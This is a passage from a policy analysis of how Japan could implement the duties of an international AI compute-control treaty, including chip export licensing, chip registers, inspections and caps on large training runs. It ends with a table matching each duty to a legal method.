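Later approval is riskier when a treaty imposes a permanent duty, since a refusal would put Japan in breach. It suits emergency changes, informal arrangements and controls adopted before ratification, because the government can withdraw these without breaking a treaty.

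These safeguards meet the objection fairly well for export lists, which ministers already change by order, but poorly for a domestic cap on training. The main question with a cap is whether the state should forbid the activity at all, and parliament should decide it in an act, even if that takes longer.

### Matching the methods to the duties

A government can combine these methods. Japan could control advanced chips by order soon after signing, ratify once the Diet had passed a register law that would take effect later, and accept inspections through a later protocol. The table gives the most suitable method for each duty, assuming the agreement resembles MIRI's draft.

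| Duty | Most suitable method | What would still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. License chip exports | Informal coordination, then provisional application | Ordinary processors, if only the treaty powers cover them |
| 2. License exports and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Informal coordination for machines; a later starting date for repairs | The EU's amendment on repairs, and laws for domestic sales |
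| 3. Control transfers of technology and model weights | Informal coordination for technology; a later starting date for weights | In Japan, an amendment covering a company's own copies abroad |
| 4. Control remote access to computing power | A later starting date | The EU's amendment, and ownership tests in all three countries |
| 5. Register chips and report their production and transfer | A sleeping law, with thresholds that ministers can change by order | The vote on the law |
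| 6. Admit international inspectors | A sleeping law or a separate protocol | Rules on trade secrets and access to private premises |
| 7. License or cap large training runs at home | A sleeping law in its own bill, with a later starting date | Political opposition, and in the EU a possible change to the AI Act |
| 8. Punish breaches and share information with the treaty body | One bill amending the existing acts | The vote on penalties, and EU consent to share some data |
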